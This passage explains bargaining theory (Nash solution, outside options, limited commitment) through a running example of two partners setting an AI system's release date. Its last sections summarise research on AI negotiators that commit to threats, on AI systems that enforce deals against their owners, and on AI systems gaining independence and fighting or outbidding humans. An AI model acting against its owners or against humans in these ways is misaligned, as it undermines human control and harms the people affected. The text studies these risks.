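E and C could face similar objections. If they would otherwise compete, a regulator might see C's payment of 33 as paying a rival to stay out of the market. If C had the better fallback and E paid C to cut its testing short, the payment could look like a bribe even if it were legal. If E and C avoid payments for such reasons, they can bargain only over the release date, and E's better fallback again brings it forward to month 4.

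### When money is no substitute

Some people won't sell a right that the other side wants to buy. Medema describes a 1999 study by Ward Farnsworth of 20 nuisance lawsuits in which the court had given one side a clear right and bargaining afterwards looked easy. The lawyers reported that nobody had tried to bargain in any of them, and blamed bad feeling and an unwillingness to trade such rights for cash. Richard Posner replied that the courts might already have given the rights to whoever valued them most. But the lawyers did not think the opposite ruling would have led to bargaining either. If they were right, the fallback set by the court would have been the final outcome whichever side won.

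Divorce raises a similar problem. If both spouses must consent, the one who wants to leave has to compensate the other, but no amount of money may be enough to make up for seeing the children less. The couple then stays married, even though they would divorce if the law let either spouse leave alone. *The Becker-Coase Theorem Reconsidered* (Chiappori, Iyigun and Weiss, 2015) shows that the law has no effect on divorce rates only if payoffs are transferable both during the marriage and after it. In practice the effect may be small. Medema reports that Justin Wolfers found US divorce rates jumped after states allowed one spouse to divorce alone, but the rise largely disappeared within a decade.

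A partner's refusal to accept money matters only if that partner would be the one paid. In the main example C pays E, so the deal doesn't depend on whether C's staff would accept cash for a shorter delay. The deal fails if E won't take money for waiting, or if C won't pay for time it believes it is owed. The date then goes back to month 4.

A milder version of the problem is that people often ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Medema concludes that this gap is larger for health, safety and the environment than for ordinary goods, and that it shrinks with experience. If C starts with the right to block release, it may therefore put a higher price on each month of delay than if it had to buy that month from E. This moves the release date towards the preference of whichever partner holds the right.

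### Private information

Suppose C doesn't know whether E's fallback loss is 34 or 100, thinks the two equally likely, and can make one final offer. C can offer month 6 and pay E 2, which E will accept either way, for a gain of 62. Or it can offer month 6 and demand 64 from E. E accepts that only if its fallback loss is 100, in which case C gains 128, so C gains 64 on average. C makes the demand because its average gain is higher. If E's fallback loss is 34, E refuses and the partnership breaks up, even though the partners could have shared a gain of 62.

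C can't avoid this by offering E a choice among combinations of date and payment. E ranks them in the same order whatever its fallback is, so its choice wouldn't reveal the fallback. Hidden fallbacks therefore leave the agreed date at month 6 but make breakdown more likely, in which case each partner gets its fallback.

Private preferences about the date affect the date chosen. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2002) proves that when payoffs are quadratic, as they are here, and each side's valuation is private, no way of bargaining is fully efficient. On average, the result is too close to what would happen without an agreement. The date will tend to be too early if E can release alone, and too late if C can block release. *An experimental study of the effect of private information* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) found more inefficiency and more of this bias when payoffs were private, and many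 failed negotiations. However, Medema describes earlier experiments in which hiding the payoffs made much less difference.

### Payments that nobody can enforce

*Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists perfectly enforceable contracts among Coase's conditions. Partners with a non-binding agreement lack such contracts, which is probably the most serious difficulty for E and C.

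If C promises to pay 33 after the release, E will already have waited by then, and C will have no reason to pay. Without the money, E would have done better to break up. If C pays first and E can release alone, E can take the money and release the next day. Monthly instalments limit how much either partner can lose at once, but one of them can still cheat in the last month. If both foresee that, they may never start, unless they expect to need each other after the release.

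E should therefore count only the money it can rely on. Suppose C deposits 10 with a third party, who will pay E once it has waited as agreed, and only promises the other 23. E is then in the same position as if C had only 10. Release comes after about 4.6 months instead of 6, and E's better fallback again brings the date forward.

### Trading one issue for another

Partners who can't use money can still bundle issues, settling several in one agreement so that each concedes on the issues it cares less about. Suppose C has a block of computing time worth 40 to E and 20 to C. If C hands it over as part of the deal, the Nash solution sets the release at about 5.8 months, with gains of about 40 for E and 42 for C. Both gain more than with cash alone because E values the computing time more than C does.

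The bundle replaces money only in part. If E's fallback loss were 100 instead of 34, the same bundle would lead to release after about 7.2 months. The improvement in E's fallback thus brings the date forward by about 1.4 months, compared with 2 months when the partners could bargain only over the date. C hands over the same block in both cases, so the partners can adjust only the date. With enough cash on top of the block, they could vary the payment instead and would release after 6 months in both cases.

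Computing time also has a practical advantage over a single advance payment, because C can supply it monthly and stop if E releases early. The last month remains a problem, as it does with instalments.

Bundling can also get around a ban on payments. The FTC found that in about a quarter of settlements with the first generic firm to challenge a patent, the generic firm agreed to wait before selling its version, and the brand-name firm agreed not to sell a competing generic version of its own drug. That promise was worth money to the generic firm even without a cash payment. Edlin and colleagues consider such deals especially likely to break antitrust law.

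## Which fallback counts

The examples so far gave each partner a single fallback loss, but E and C can fail to agree in several ways. They might stay together and keep arguing while the system remains unreleased, which gives each its stalemate payoff. One of them might leave for good, which gives each its exit payoff. Or one might hurt the other on purpose, say by pulling its engineers off the project until the other gives in. In that case, the fallback depends on what the partners threaten to do.

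A strike shows the difference between stalemate and exit. The stalemate payoffs are what each side gets while the strike lasts, when the workers live on strike pay and the firm loses sales. The workers' exit payoffs are the wages they could earn elsewhere. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) argue that the stalemate payoffs belong in the threat point. They report that economists who model wage talks commonly use the exit payoffs instead.

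The choice of fallback can move E and C's release by almost two months. Suppose each would lose 100 in a stalemate. If the partnership ended, C would also lose 100, but E would lose only 34. If E's exit loss is used in the threat point, they release after 4 months, as before. If it matters only when E would really leave, they release after about 5.83 months.

### Alternating offers

Nash's axioms don't describe how the talks proceed, so they can't settle which fallback to use. Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 does describe the talks. E proposes a date, and C either accepts it or refuses and proposes another. E can then accept or refuse in turn, and they may continue for as long as they like. Each refusal costs both of them something. (Assume that offers are only days apart, so the talks themselves hardly use up the calendar.)

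Rubinstein looked for strategies that remain each party's best choice at every point in the talks, whatever has happened before. Such strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats. For example, C can ignore E's announcement that month 3 is its final offer if E would accept a later date once C had refused.

Suppose that each refusal shrinks both partners' gains from any later agreement by 10%, with gains measured from the stalemate losses of 100. When E makes an offer, it picks the earliest date that C will accept, which is the date that leaves C indifferent between accepting now and making its own offer in the next round. C reasons the same way about E. The two dates therefore satisfy

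C's gain at E's date = 0.9 × C's gain at C's date

E's gain at C's date = 0.9 × E's gain at E's date

E would propose about 5.72 months and C about 6.28. Whoever goes first gets its date at once, since the other has no reason to wait. If a refusal leads to a loss of 1% instead of 10%, E proposes 5.97 months and C proposes 6.03, so a partner gains very little by going first.

As the loss from a refusal shrinks, both dates approach month 6, the Nash solution. C's gain is 10% lower at E's date than at C's own, and E's gain is 10% lower at C's date than at E's own, so the product of the two gains is the same at both dates. Two dates with the same product can merge only where the product is highest, which is at the Nash solution.

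It is easier to see why no other outcome is an equilibrium if E and C are splitting $100, with the same 10% loss after a refusal. Let M be the most a proposer can get in any equilibrium, and m the least. A party that refuses becomes the next proposer, so refusing is worth at least 0.9m and at most 0.9M. A proposer therefore gets at most 100 − 0.9m and at least 100 − 0.9M. This means M − m can be no more than 0.9(M − m), so M and m must be equal. Every equilibrium gives the proposer 100/1.9, or about $52.63.

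The result is less robust than this proof may suggest. If E goes first and each round costs a fixed amount of money instead of a percentage, E gets the entire sum when its cost per round is even slightly lower than C's. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Avner Shaked in which three parties must all agree and every possible division is an equilibrium, as long as delay isn't too costly.

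### Impatience and the risk of breakdown

The 10% loss could have two sources. The partners may be impatient, so that an agreement next month is worth less to them than the same agreement today. Or they may be perfectly patient but fear that something will end the talks, such as a funder pulling out. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses both versions. Each has a single equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible.

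The threat point, however, depends on whether the partners are patient. Impatient partners who keep refusing end up in an endless stalemate, so the threat point is their stalemate payoffs. Patient partners who keep refusing will eventually suffer a breakdown, so the threat point is their payoffs after it. If the partners are patient and the funder's departure would leave E with a loss of 34 and C with a loss of 100, they release after 4 months. E gets that date without making a threat, because C knows that every refusal risks a departure that would hurt C much more than E.

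Usually both pressures are present. If outside events end partnerships like this one at rate λ and a partner discounts the future at rate ρ, the threat point lies a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the way from the stalemate payoff to the breakdown payoff, according to the survey by Binmore and colleagues. When the two rates are equal, E's loss at the threat point is 67, halfway between 100 and 34, and the release comes after about 5.2 months. So if both partners think the partnership is fragile, the decision should give more weight to the preferences of whichever partner would do better after a collapse.

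Differences in the partners' impatience also matter. If stalemate is the threat point and C discounts the future twice as fast as E, E's exponent in the asymmetric Nash solution is 2/3 and the release date moves from month 6 to about month 5. An analyst can therefore estimate the exponents from the discount rates rather than inferring them from the release date. But the same preferences about delay can also be written with equal discount rates and differently shaped payoffs, which makes the exponents equal. The exponents can therefore be interpreted as "power" only after the payoff scales are fixed.

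The risk of breakdown may also come from the bargaining itself. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each party chooses how tough to be. Toughness raises a party's share if they agree but makes a breakdown more likely. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so less reason to be tough, which leads two otherwise identical parties to an equal split. In his first example, talks break down half the time, although other assumptions make the risk as small as one likes. If real talks break down this way, without anyone deciding to leave, the payoffs after a breakdown matter even when neither party would choose them.

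### Leaving by choice

Suppose no outside event threatens the partnership, but E can leave whenever it has just refused an offer from C. Without the option to leave, they would release after 6 months, and E would lose 36.

If E would lose 50 by leaving, E can threaten to leave unless C agrees to month 5, but C has no reason to believe the threat. After a refusal, E would lose about 36 by continuing to talk, which is better than leaving, so E would stay. The date remains month 6, as it would if E could not leave.

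If E would lose 34 by leaving, its threat to leave is credible, since E would rather go than accept month 6. C would lose 100 if E left, so C offers the latest date that keeps E in the partnership. That date satisfies x² = 34, which gives about 5.83 months. E can't get an earlier date by making the next offer. If E proposes month 5, C refuses and then offers 5.83, and E does no better by leaving.

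Economists call this the outside-option principle. It starts from the Nash solution with the stalemate payoffs as the threat point. If that solution gives both parties at least their exit payoffs, the exit payoffs make no difference. If one party would do better by leaving than under that solution, that party gets the equivalent of its exit payoff and the other gets the best outcome consistent with that. If both could leave at a loss of less than 36, E would accept only a date before month 6, and C only a date after it, so without side payments they would split up.

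| E's exit loss | Release if exit is only a limit | Release if exit is the threat point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 50 | 6 months | 4.6 months |
| 34 | 5.83 months | 4 months |
| 15.3 | 3.9 months | 3 months |

C's exit loss and both partners' stalemate losses are 100 in every row. In the last column, every reduction in E's exit loss makes the release earlier. In the middle column, the release date doesn't change until E's exit loss falls below 36. Below 36, the agreement leaves E exactly as well off as exiting would.

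At an exit loss of 34, C's implied weight is 0.49 in the middle column and 0.33 in the last. The earlier formula, in which each partner's weight equals the other's share of the total gain, also no longer holds once the limit takes effect. Measured from the stalemate, E gains 66 and C gains about 62, so the formula would give C a weight of 0.52.

Side payments sharpen the contrast. With E's exit loss of 34 in the threat point, C had to pay E 33 for a release after 6 months. Under the outside-option principle, C pays 2, just enough to cover the difference between 36 and 34. A company that announces a lucrative alternative to get better terms may therefore gain almost nothing. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found that the principle predicted their subjects' deals well compared with the conventional threat point.

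### Exceptions to the principle

The derivation assumed that E can leave only after hearing and refusing C's offer, so C always has a last chance to keep E. Binmore and colleagues think this captures ordinary face-to-face bargaining. Shaked considered markets where people make deals quickly by telephone, and a party can hang up as soon as the other refuses its offer. E can then present its offer as final. C believes the offer is final in some equilibria but not in others, so the model no longer predicts a single outcome.

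The principle can also fail when leaving would waste almost nothing. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* describes an inventor who has designed a product worth 10 and has a contract requiring the manufacturer to pay her 9 if it starts production. The manufacturer would prefer to renegotiate. Its exit option is to produce under the existing contract and keep 1, which is less than the 5 it would get from an equal split. According to the principle, this option should be irrelevant, and the inventor should end up with 5.

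But suppose both expect the manufacturer to produce under the contract as soon as she refuses a new offer. She then refuses anything below 9. The manufacturer expects to get only 1 next period as well, so it would rather produce now than wait, and the expectation proves correct. It ends up with 1, less than it would have got without the option to produce. The equal split is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one occurs. This exception doesn't arise in the main example, because E's departure would be very wasteful, raising the combined loss from 72 to 134.

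Competition between buyers can also produce a wide range of prices. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, studies a seller who can sell to one of two buyers. If the good is worth 10 to one buyer and 6 to the other, the principle predicts a price of 6 when everyone is very patient. The seller would get 5, half of 10, from the first buyer alone, but the second buyer's willingness to pay up to 6 raises the price to 6. However, any price from 5 to 10 is possible in some equilibrium. Abreu and Manea rule out the other prices with further conditions, including that a failed negotiation with a buyer should not make trade with that buyer much more likely. This condition sounds reasonable, but it is an additional assumption about what people expect.

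### Divorce or an uncooperative marriage

Economists who study families also disagreed about which fallback to use. Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown in 1980, and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney in 1981, applied bargaining theory to married couples and used divorce as the fallback. In their models, a spouse who would do well alone has more influence over what the couple buys and how they spend their time.

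In 1993 Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak proposed a different fallback, which they called separate spheres. The couple stay married but stop cooperating. Each spouse does the tasks that custom assigns to husbands or wives and decides alone how much to do. This fallback fits a quarrel about housework better than divorce does, because few people would divorce over housework and both spouses know it.

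The two models make different predictions about public policy. Suppose a government switches a child allowance of 100 from fathers to mothers. If the mother would have custody after a divorce, she would receive the allowance then under either policy. The switch therefore changes neither spouse's divorce payoff, and the divorce model predicts no effect on how they live. But in an uncooperative marriage, each spouse controls the money they receive, so the switch raises the mother's fallback by 100 and lowers the father's by 100. If they can transfer money freely and split the gain from cooperating equally, she ends up 100 better off.

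By contrast, a change in how courts divide property after a divorce shifts every couple's decisions in the divorce model but has no direct effect in the separate-spheres model.

The outside-option principle uses both fallbacks. An uncooperative marriage is the threat point, and divorce is a limit that matters only when one spouse would otherwise leave. A new divorce law would then help some spouses a lot and most not at all. But if quarrels sometimes end marriages that neither spouse had decided to end, divorce also enters the threat point, to the extent that the couple fear it. So the right model may well differ between stable couples and those close to separating, and an average over all couples could hide this difference.

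### Threats that the partners choose

So far, the stalemate losses have been fixed at 100. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash let the parties choose what would happen if they failed to agree. First, each independently commits to a threat. Then they bargain, and the threat point is the payoffs they would get if both threats were carried out.

Suppose E can threaten to withdraw its engineers if there is no agreement. This would raise E's own loss by 20 and C's by 50. C can threaten to cut off E's access to its test data, which would raise C's loss by 10 and E's by 25. The Nash solution without side payments gives these release dates:

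| | C makes no threat | C threatens to cut access |
|---|---|---|
| E makes no threat | 6.0 months | 6.3 months |
| E threatens to withdraw engineers | 5.5 months | 5.8 months |

E gets an earlier date by making its threat, whatever C does, and C gets a later date by making its own. Both therefore threaten, and they release after about 5.8 months. Without an agreement, E would now lose 145 and C 160, yet E does better than it did when each would have lost 100. A party can gain by making its own fallback worse, as long as it also makes the other's sufficiently worse. Nash proved that such a game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

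For the bargaining stage, Nash had both parties make a single demand at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for, and otherwise they carry out their threats. But any efficient agreement can be an equilibrium of this game. If C is certain to insist on month 9, E's best reply is to ask for month 9 too, provided this beats E's threat payoff. Nash therefore added a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible. Asking for more now risks disagreement, so each party raises its demand only until a 1% larger gain would cut the chance of agreement by 1%. As the uncertainty shrinks, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

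All this requires E to carry out its threat if the talks fail. But once they have failed, E could save 20 by leaving its engineers where they are. If C expects E to leave them there, the threat has no effect. Nash acknowledged this problem and assumed that something compels the parties to carry out their threats. E might commit itself by signing a contract that lends the engineers to another firm unless C agrees by Friday. But such arrangements are hard to find, and Binmore and colleagues share Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can bind themselves like this.

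Without any commitment, each partner chooses in every round how to treat the other while they negotiate. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* finds that this case can have many equilibria if the parties are patient enough. Some involve long delays, even though both parties are rational and know everything relevant. The fallback then depends partly on what each partner expects the other to do.

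Abreu and Pearce (2007) show in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* how reputation could take the place of commitment. They add a small chance that either party is stubborn by nature and follows some fixed strategy regardless of the consequences. A rational party can then benefit from imitating a stubborn one. The best type to imitate demands the share that Nash's theory of threats would give it, accepts nothing less, and carries out Nash's recommended threat in every round until the other side concedes. E would withdraw its engineers at once and keep them away until C conceded, because bringing them back earlier would show C that E was only pretending.

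By imitating this type, a party can guarantee itself almost exactly its payoff in Nash's theory. Both parties can do this, so their payoffs approach Nash's prediction as the chance that either is really stubborn approaches zero. This strongly supports Nash's prediction, because theory otherwise allows any efficient division in this game that both parties would accept.

However, the result holds only if the parties can end the contest by signing an enforceable agreement that governs everything afterwards. Abreu and Pearce note that when they can't, a wide range of outcomes remains possible even with the small chance of stubbornness, because a party that concedes has no guarantee of what it will get next. E and C could therefore rely on the result if they were bargaining over an amendment to their contract, but it gives much weaker grounds for using Nash's threats if they can only exchange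 promises about the date.

### AI systems that can commit

AI systems that negotiate for their owners, or for themselves, might be able to make commitments that people can't. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving advanced AI, models this kind of bargaining. Two AI systems first choose their bargaining procedures. Once each knows the other's procedure, they report their demands and what each will do if the demands are incompatible, such as walking away or starting a conflict. The systems therefore choose the fallback, as in Nash's model.

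AI systems that can make binding commitments could undermine the outside-option principle. In the earlier case, a stalemate costs each partner 100 and E can leave at a loss of 50. C could ignore E's threat to leave because E would not carry it out. But if E's AI negotiator can commit to leaving unless C agrees to release just after month 2, and can prove this to C, C's best reply is to accept. C's system could also commit to refusing any release before month 7. E would then accept month 7, because it would lose 49 instead of the 50 it would lose by leaving. If both systems make these commitments, E leaves and loses 50 while C loses 100. Release after 6 months would have cost each partner 36.

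DiGiovanni points out that the commitments can be conditional, because each procedure (he calls it a program) can take information about the other as input. C's program might agree to month 6 if E's program would too, and hold out for a later date only against a program that is certain to give in. This lets the systems avoid a collision between two rigid demands but doesn't guarantee that they will. A system may also refuse to learn what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. If both do this, each may lock in a high demand without knowing about the other's.

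The model deliberately doesn't assume that the systems will reach an equilibrium, or even have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments, so it doesn't predict a release date or a set of weights. It does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni lists ways developers might make commitments verifiable, such as interpretability tools that let one party inspect the other's AI system, but he presents these as capabilities that AI systems might develop. Until they do, an AI negotiator's threat to leave, like a human's, is credible only if leaving would be better than continuing to talk.

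## How weights change during a partnership

So far E and C have had only one system to release. Partners who work together for years face the same kind of decision repeatedly, and their exit payoffs change between decisions. Whether the weights change too depends on how firmly the partners can bind themselves. With full commitment, they make a plan at the start and neither can get out of it. With no commitment, they bargain afresh every time. With limited commitment, they can make plans together, but each may leave whenever leaving is better for that partner.

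### Three releases in a row

Suppose E and C release three systems in turn, and on each one E loses x² and C loses (12 − x)². C's exit loss and both partners' stalemate losses stay at 100 per system. E's exit loss is also 100 at the first release. Before the second, another company offers to take over E's share of the work, which lowers E's exit loss to 34 per system. Before the third, the company withdraws its offer, and E's exit loss returns to 100. Neither partner expects these changes, and each time both believe the new figure is permanent.

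| How the partners decide | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Limited commitment | 6 months | 5.83 months | 5.83 months |
| Fresh bargaining, exit only a limit | 6 months | 5.83 months | 6 months |
| Fresh bargaining, exit as threat point | 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |

With full commitment, E can't use the offer, so nothing changes. With limited commitment, E can use it to threaten to leave. As before, an exit loss of 34 makes the threat credible, so the partners move the date to 5.83 months, just early enough to keep E.

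When the offer disappears, the date stays at 5.83 months. E loses 34 and C loses 38 at that date, but each would lose 100 by leaving. C would prefer to return to month 6, but it can't credibly threaten to leave over the difference.

The date of the second release is 5.83 months whether the partners are following a plan or bargaining afresh under the outside-option principle, so we need the third release to distinguish the two. Tests of commitment between spouses use the same idea. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether past wage changes affect the hours couples work today.

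Bargaining again over each decision can also leave both partners worse off, because they lose the benefit of using the same weights every time. When they release the three systems after 6, 4 and 6 months, E loses 88 in total and C loses 136. If they released each system after 5⅓ months instead, E would lose about 85 and C about 133.

The change in date depended on the partners' belief that the offer was permanent. Suppose both had known that it covered only the second system, and that E would lose 100 on the third if it left. E would then have lost 134 over the two systems by leaving, and only 72 by staying at month 6. E would have stayed, and the date would not have moved.

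An unexpected offer that later disappears can be worth more to E under limited commitment than under fresh bargaining. If E's exit loss had fallen to 15.3 instead of 34, the last two dates would both have been 3.9 months under limited commitment, and E's total loss over the three releases would have been about 67. Under fresh bargaining with exit as the threat point, the dates would have been 3 and 6 months, and E's total loss would have been about 81.

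### The participation constraint and the updating rule

In each period, a partner stays only if

expected loss from now on under the plan ≤ expected loss from now on after leaving

where later losses count for less if the partner is impatient. This is the participation constraint, and E and C each have one. In the example the two constraints leave a range of dates that both partners will accept. The range runs from 2 to 10 months when both exit losses are 100, and from 2 to 5.83 months when E's is 34. The partners keep the previous date if it lies within the current range. Otherwise they move it to the nearest end of the range, and it stays there until a later range excludes it.

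Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, found this rule for a firm that is neutral towards risk and a worker who dislikes it. Either can break the contract without penalty and hire or work at the market wage, which varies at random. In the best contract that neither will want to break, each market wage has a fixed range of contract wages around it, and the contract wage changes only as much as needed to fall within the current range. Suppose the range is 18 to 24 when the market wage is 20, and 22 to 31 when it is 28. A worker on 19 gets a rise to 22 when the market wage reaches 28, and stays on 22 when the market wage falls back to 20.

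In Chiappori and colleagues' version of the rule, a partner's new weight is its old weight plus a multiplier, which is zero unless that partner would otherwise leave. If E and C start with weights of 1 each, E's weight rises to about 1.058 at the second release and C's stays at 1. C's share of the total weight is then 0.486, and 12 times that is 5.83 months. At the third release both multipliers are zero, so the weights don't change. Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon based a general method for solving such problems on this running total of multipliers.

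*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) models two households whose incomes vary and who help each other through bad times without an enforceable contract. If either breaks the arrangement, each lives on its own income from then on. The one that broke it may also suffer a direct penalty, such as a reprimand from the village council. Such penalties relax the participation constraint. If E would also lose 5 in reputation by leaving, its exit loss would be 39 instead of 34, and the date would stay at month 6.

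A threat to end all cooperation after a breach may seem hard to believe, since both households would gain by starting again. Ligon and colleagues answer that the households can instead switch to the efficient arrangement that is worst for whoever broke the old one. The other household then has no reason to renegotiate, because it is getting the best deal it can. If C refused to release at 5.83 months and tried to reopen the plan, E and C would move to month 2, where C does no better than by leaving. If C expects this, it keeps to the plan. The argument depends on that expectation. Partners who expect a reopened plan to lead to ordinary bargaining will go back to month 6.

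The updating rule also doesn't determine the starting weights. Ligon and colleagues show that varying the starting weights produces every efficient arrangement, so the partners still need something like the Nash solution to choose month 6 for the first release. If they had started at month 5, E's offer would have changed nothing, because E would already have been losing only 25.

Ligon and colleagues tested the model with data from three Indian villages. It predicted households' consumption better than a model of full insurance, and better than a version in which the weights return to their starting values whenever they can (the 6, 5.83, 6 pattern). This supports the claim that past exit options have a lasting effect. But the model explained differences in average consumption between households less well, and wealthier households tended to consume less than it predicted.

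### Whether the weights ever settle

If E and C's partnership lasts long enough, each may get several good offers. Suppose the offers are always unexpected and each reduces its recipient's exit loss to 50. The acceptable dates then run from 2 to 7.07 months when E has the offer, and from 4.93 to 10 when C has it. These ranges overlap, so the date eventually settles between 4.93 and 7.07 months. If the offers instead reduce exit losses to 34, the ranges are 2 to 5.83 and 6.17 to 10. These don't overlap, so the date keeps moving between 5.83 and 6.17 months, regardless of the date the partners started with.

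Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment*, proved that two people who insure each other end up fully insured if they are patient enough. Otherwise, even the best arrangement leaves them permanently exposed to some risk.

Kocherlakota's earlier working paper, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993), has a simple example. In each period, one of two people receives an income of 1 and the other receives nothing, with equal chances. The payoff from consuming an amount is its square root, and each period counts half as much as the one before. For the person who has the income, sharing equally from now on is worth about 1.41, while keeping everything and living alone from then on is worth 1.5, so equal sharing fails. Partial sharing is still possible, but whoever has the income must keep more than half, and the weights shift each time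 the income changes hands. If each period counted 0.6 as much as the one before, equal sharing would be worth about 1.77 and living alone 1.75, so equal sharing would just hold.

The outcome is simpler when only one side can leave. According to Kocherlakota, Marcet and Marimon proved in 1992 that one side's inability to commit has no long-run effect in a growing economy. If E could leave and C couldn't, the date could only move earlier. It would stop moving once it was early enough to keep E from leaving for the best offer E ever gets.

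### Deals made before anyone knows who will be stronger

Suppose E and C know that one of them will soon get an offer that reduces its exit loss to 9, and each is equally likely to get it. If they could commit fully, they would release after 6 months whoever got the offer, and each would lose 36. With limited commitment, they could agree to give the partner with the offer only what it needs to stay. They would then release after 3 months if E gets the offer and after 9 months if C does, for an average loss of 45 each. If they bargained again from scratch with exit as the threat point, the average loss would be about 48.

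Both would therefore choose the binding promise in advance. But once E has the offer, it loses 36 by keeping the promise and only 9 by leaving. E's earlier reasons for agreeing were sound, but they depended on the chance that C would get the offer, and that chance is gone.

Kocherlakota proved that, however patient the parties are, some fully efficient deals that both parties would find acceptable beforehand will fail later. In his example, a steady income of 0.25 gives the same average payoff as living alone. Someone who agreed to exactly that share would gain by leaving the first time they received the full income of 1.

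*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China during a possible period of very rapid AI progress. In its example, each country has 10 units of resources and an even chance of becoming strong enough to take nearly everything. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country's payoff is the logarithm of its resources, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000, and both prefer that to the gamble until one of them has more than about a 92% chance of winning. A country that becomes confident it can take most of the resources therefore has a strong reason to break the deal.

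Forethought considers several remedies. The countries could grow in step and watch each other closely, so that neither ever gains enough from a single breach to want to leave. This fails if one side can build a decisive technology in secret. They could also sign short agreements and renegotiate, but the new terms would reflect whoever had become stronger, and both might race to improve their position before the old agreement ended. More speculative proposals would reduce the payoff from leaving, for example by building AI systems that enforce the deal even against their owners. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work for such high stakes, but is more hopeful than not.

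### A jointly owned machine with a binding policy

Weights can change even under full commitment. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two owners who build a machine to act for them. They choose its policy in advance, which fixes how it will act after every possible sequence of observations. Neither owner can change the policy later, so a new exit option has no effect. Critch proved that the weights must still change if the owners hold different beliefs and the policy is Pareto optimal by those beliefs.

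After each observation, an owner's weight is proportional to

starting weight × probability that this owner's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed

Weight moves towards the owner whose beliefs assigned the observations a higher probability, given the machine's own actions. If the owners share the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the weights never change.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a payoff of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice after a red reading and to Bob after a green one, each expects 27. No fixed pair of weights could produce this second policy. If the weights start equal, a red reading changes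 them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so the robot gives Alice the cake.

The same can happen with a release date. Suppose E and C have equal starting weights and build a system that will schedule the release after a safety test. E thinks the test has an 80% chance of passing, and C thinks it has a 40% chance. Their losses still depend only on the date. After a pass, the ratio of E's weight to C's is 0.8 to 0.4, so C's weight is 1/3 and the release comes after 4 months. After a failure, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, so C's weight is 3/4 and the release comes after 9 months. E expects to lose 29 and C expects to lose 31. Both prefer this to a fixed date of month 6, which would give each a loss of 36.

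This is a bet, and at least one of them is wrong about the odds. If the true chance of passing is 60%, each loses 42 on average, which is worse than month 6. The policy is optimal only by the owners' own beliefs, which is a weak reason to adopt it when they could compare their evidence. Critch assumes they have already done this, so that each owner knows what the other believes and no longer wants to change its own mind. He calls this assumption critical, and it would fail if C's doubts came from earlier tests that E hadn't seen. E might then do better to give up some weight in return for C's information.

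Pareto optimality alone would allow a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other. Critch therefore says that a satisfactory bargain must also give each owner more than its fallback payoff, or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). If E's fallback loss were 34, it would refuse a fixed date of month 6 but accept the bet, from which it expects a loss of only 29. Choosing suitable weights isn't always enough to meet this requirement, because on a straight-line part of the frontier many policies fit the same weights, and some may leave an owner below its fallback. An owner also has a reason to exaggerate its BATNA in order to get a larger starting weight.

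Before the test, E uses its own beliefs to compare the policy with its fallback. If the test fails, E faces a nine-month wait and a loss of 81, so it would leave if it could still do so at a loss of 34. The bet therefore works only if the policy binds both owners, or if exit losses are high enough that neither wants to leave after losing the bet.

### Partners of very unequal capability

One partner's fallback may also improve steadily instead of rising and falling. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) studies this possibility by treating humanity and the world's AI systems as two parties that divide a fixed stock of resources. Mutualism is a biological term for a relationship that benefits both sides. Mohseni measures the benefit to humans against life before AI. Humans' fallback may be worse than that, because if bargaining fails, AI systems could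 fight them or outbid them for land and energy. An agreement may therefore leave humans better off than their fallback but worse off than before AI existed.

In the model, the AI side's output depends on its capability and its share of the resources. It produces at full rate only if humans get enough to sustain their labour and institutions. Otherwise it produces at a fraction of that rate, and Mohseni calls this fraction its independence. Its payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff, and the weight on the human payoff is its alignment. The asymmetric Nash solution determines the agreement. The model assumes only that AI systems act as if they have goals, not that they have feelings or conscious wishes.

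Suppose alignment is zero and independence is 70%. Cooperation with humans then accounts for 30% of the AI side's potential output, so the AI side will give up at most 30% of the resources. If humans need 20% to live as well as before AI, and sustaining their work takes no more than that, a deal that benefits both is possible. Once independence reaches 80%, no such deal exists. Greater capability alone doesn't change this, because it raises output with and without human help in the same proportion. Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible, because as the AI side's procedural power grows, the human payoff falls towards the fallback or the minimum that keeps people working, whichever is higher.

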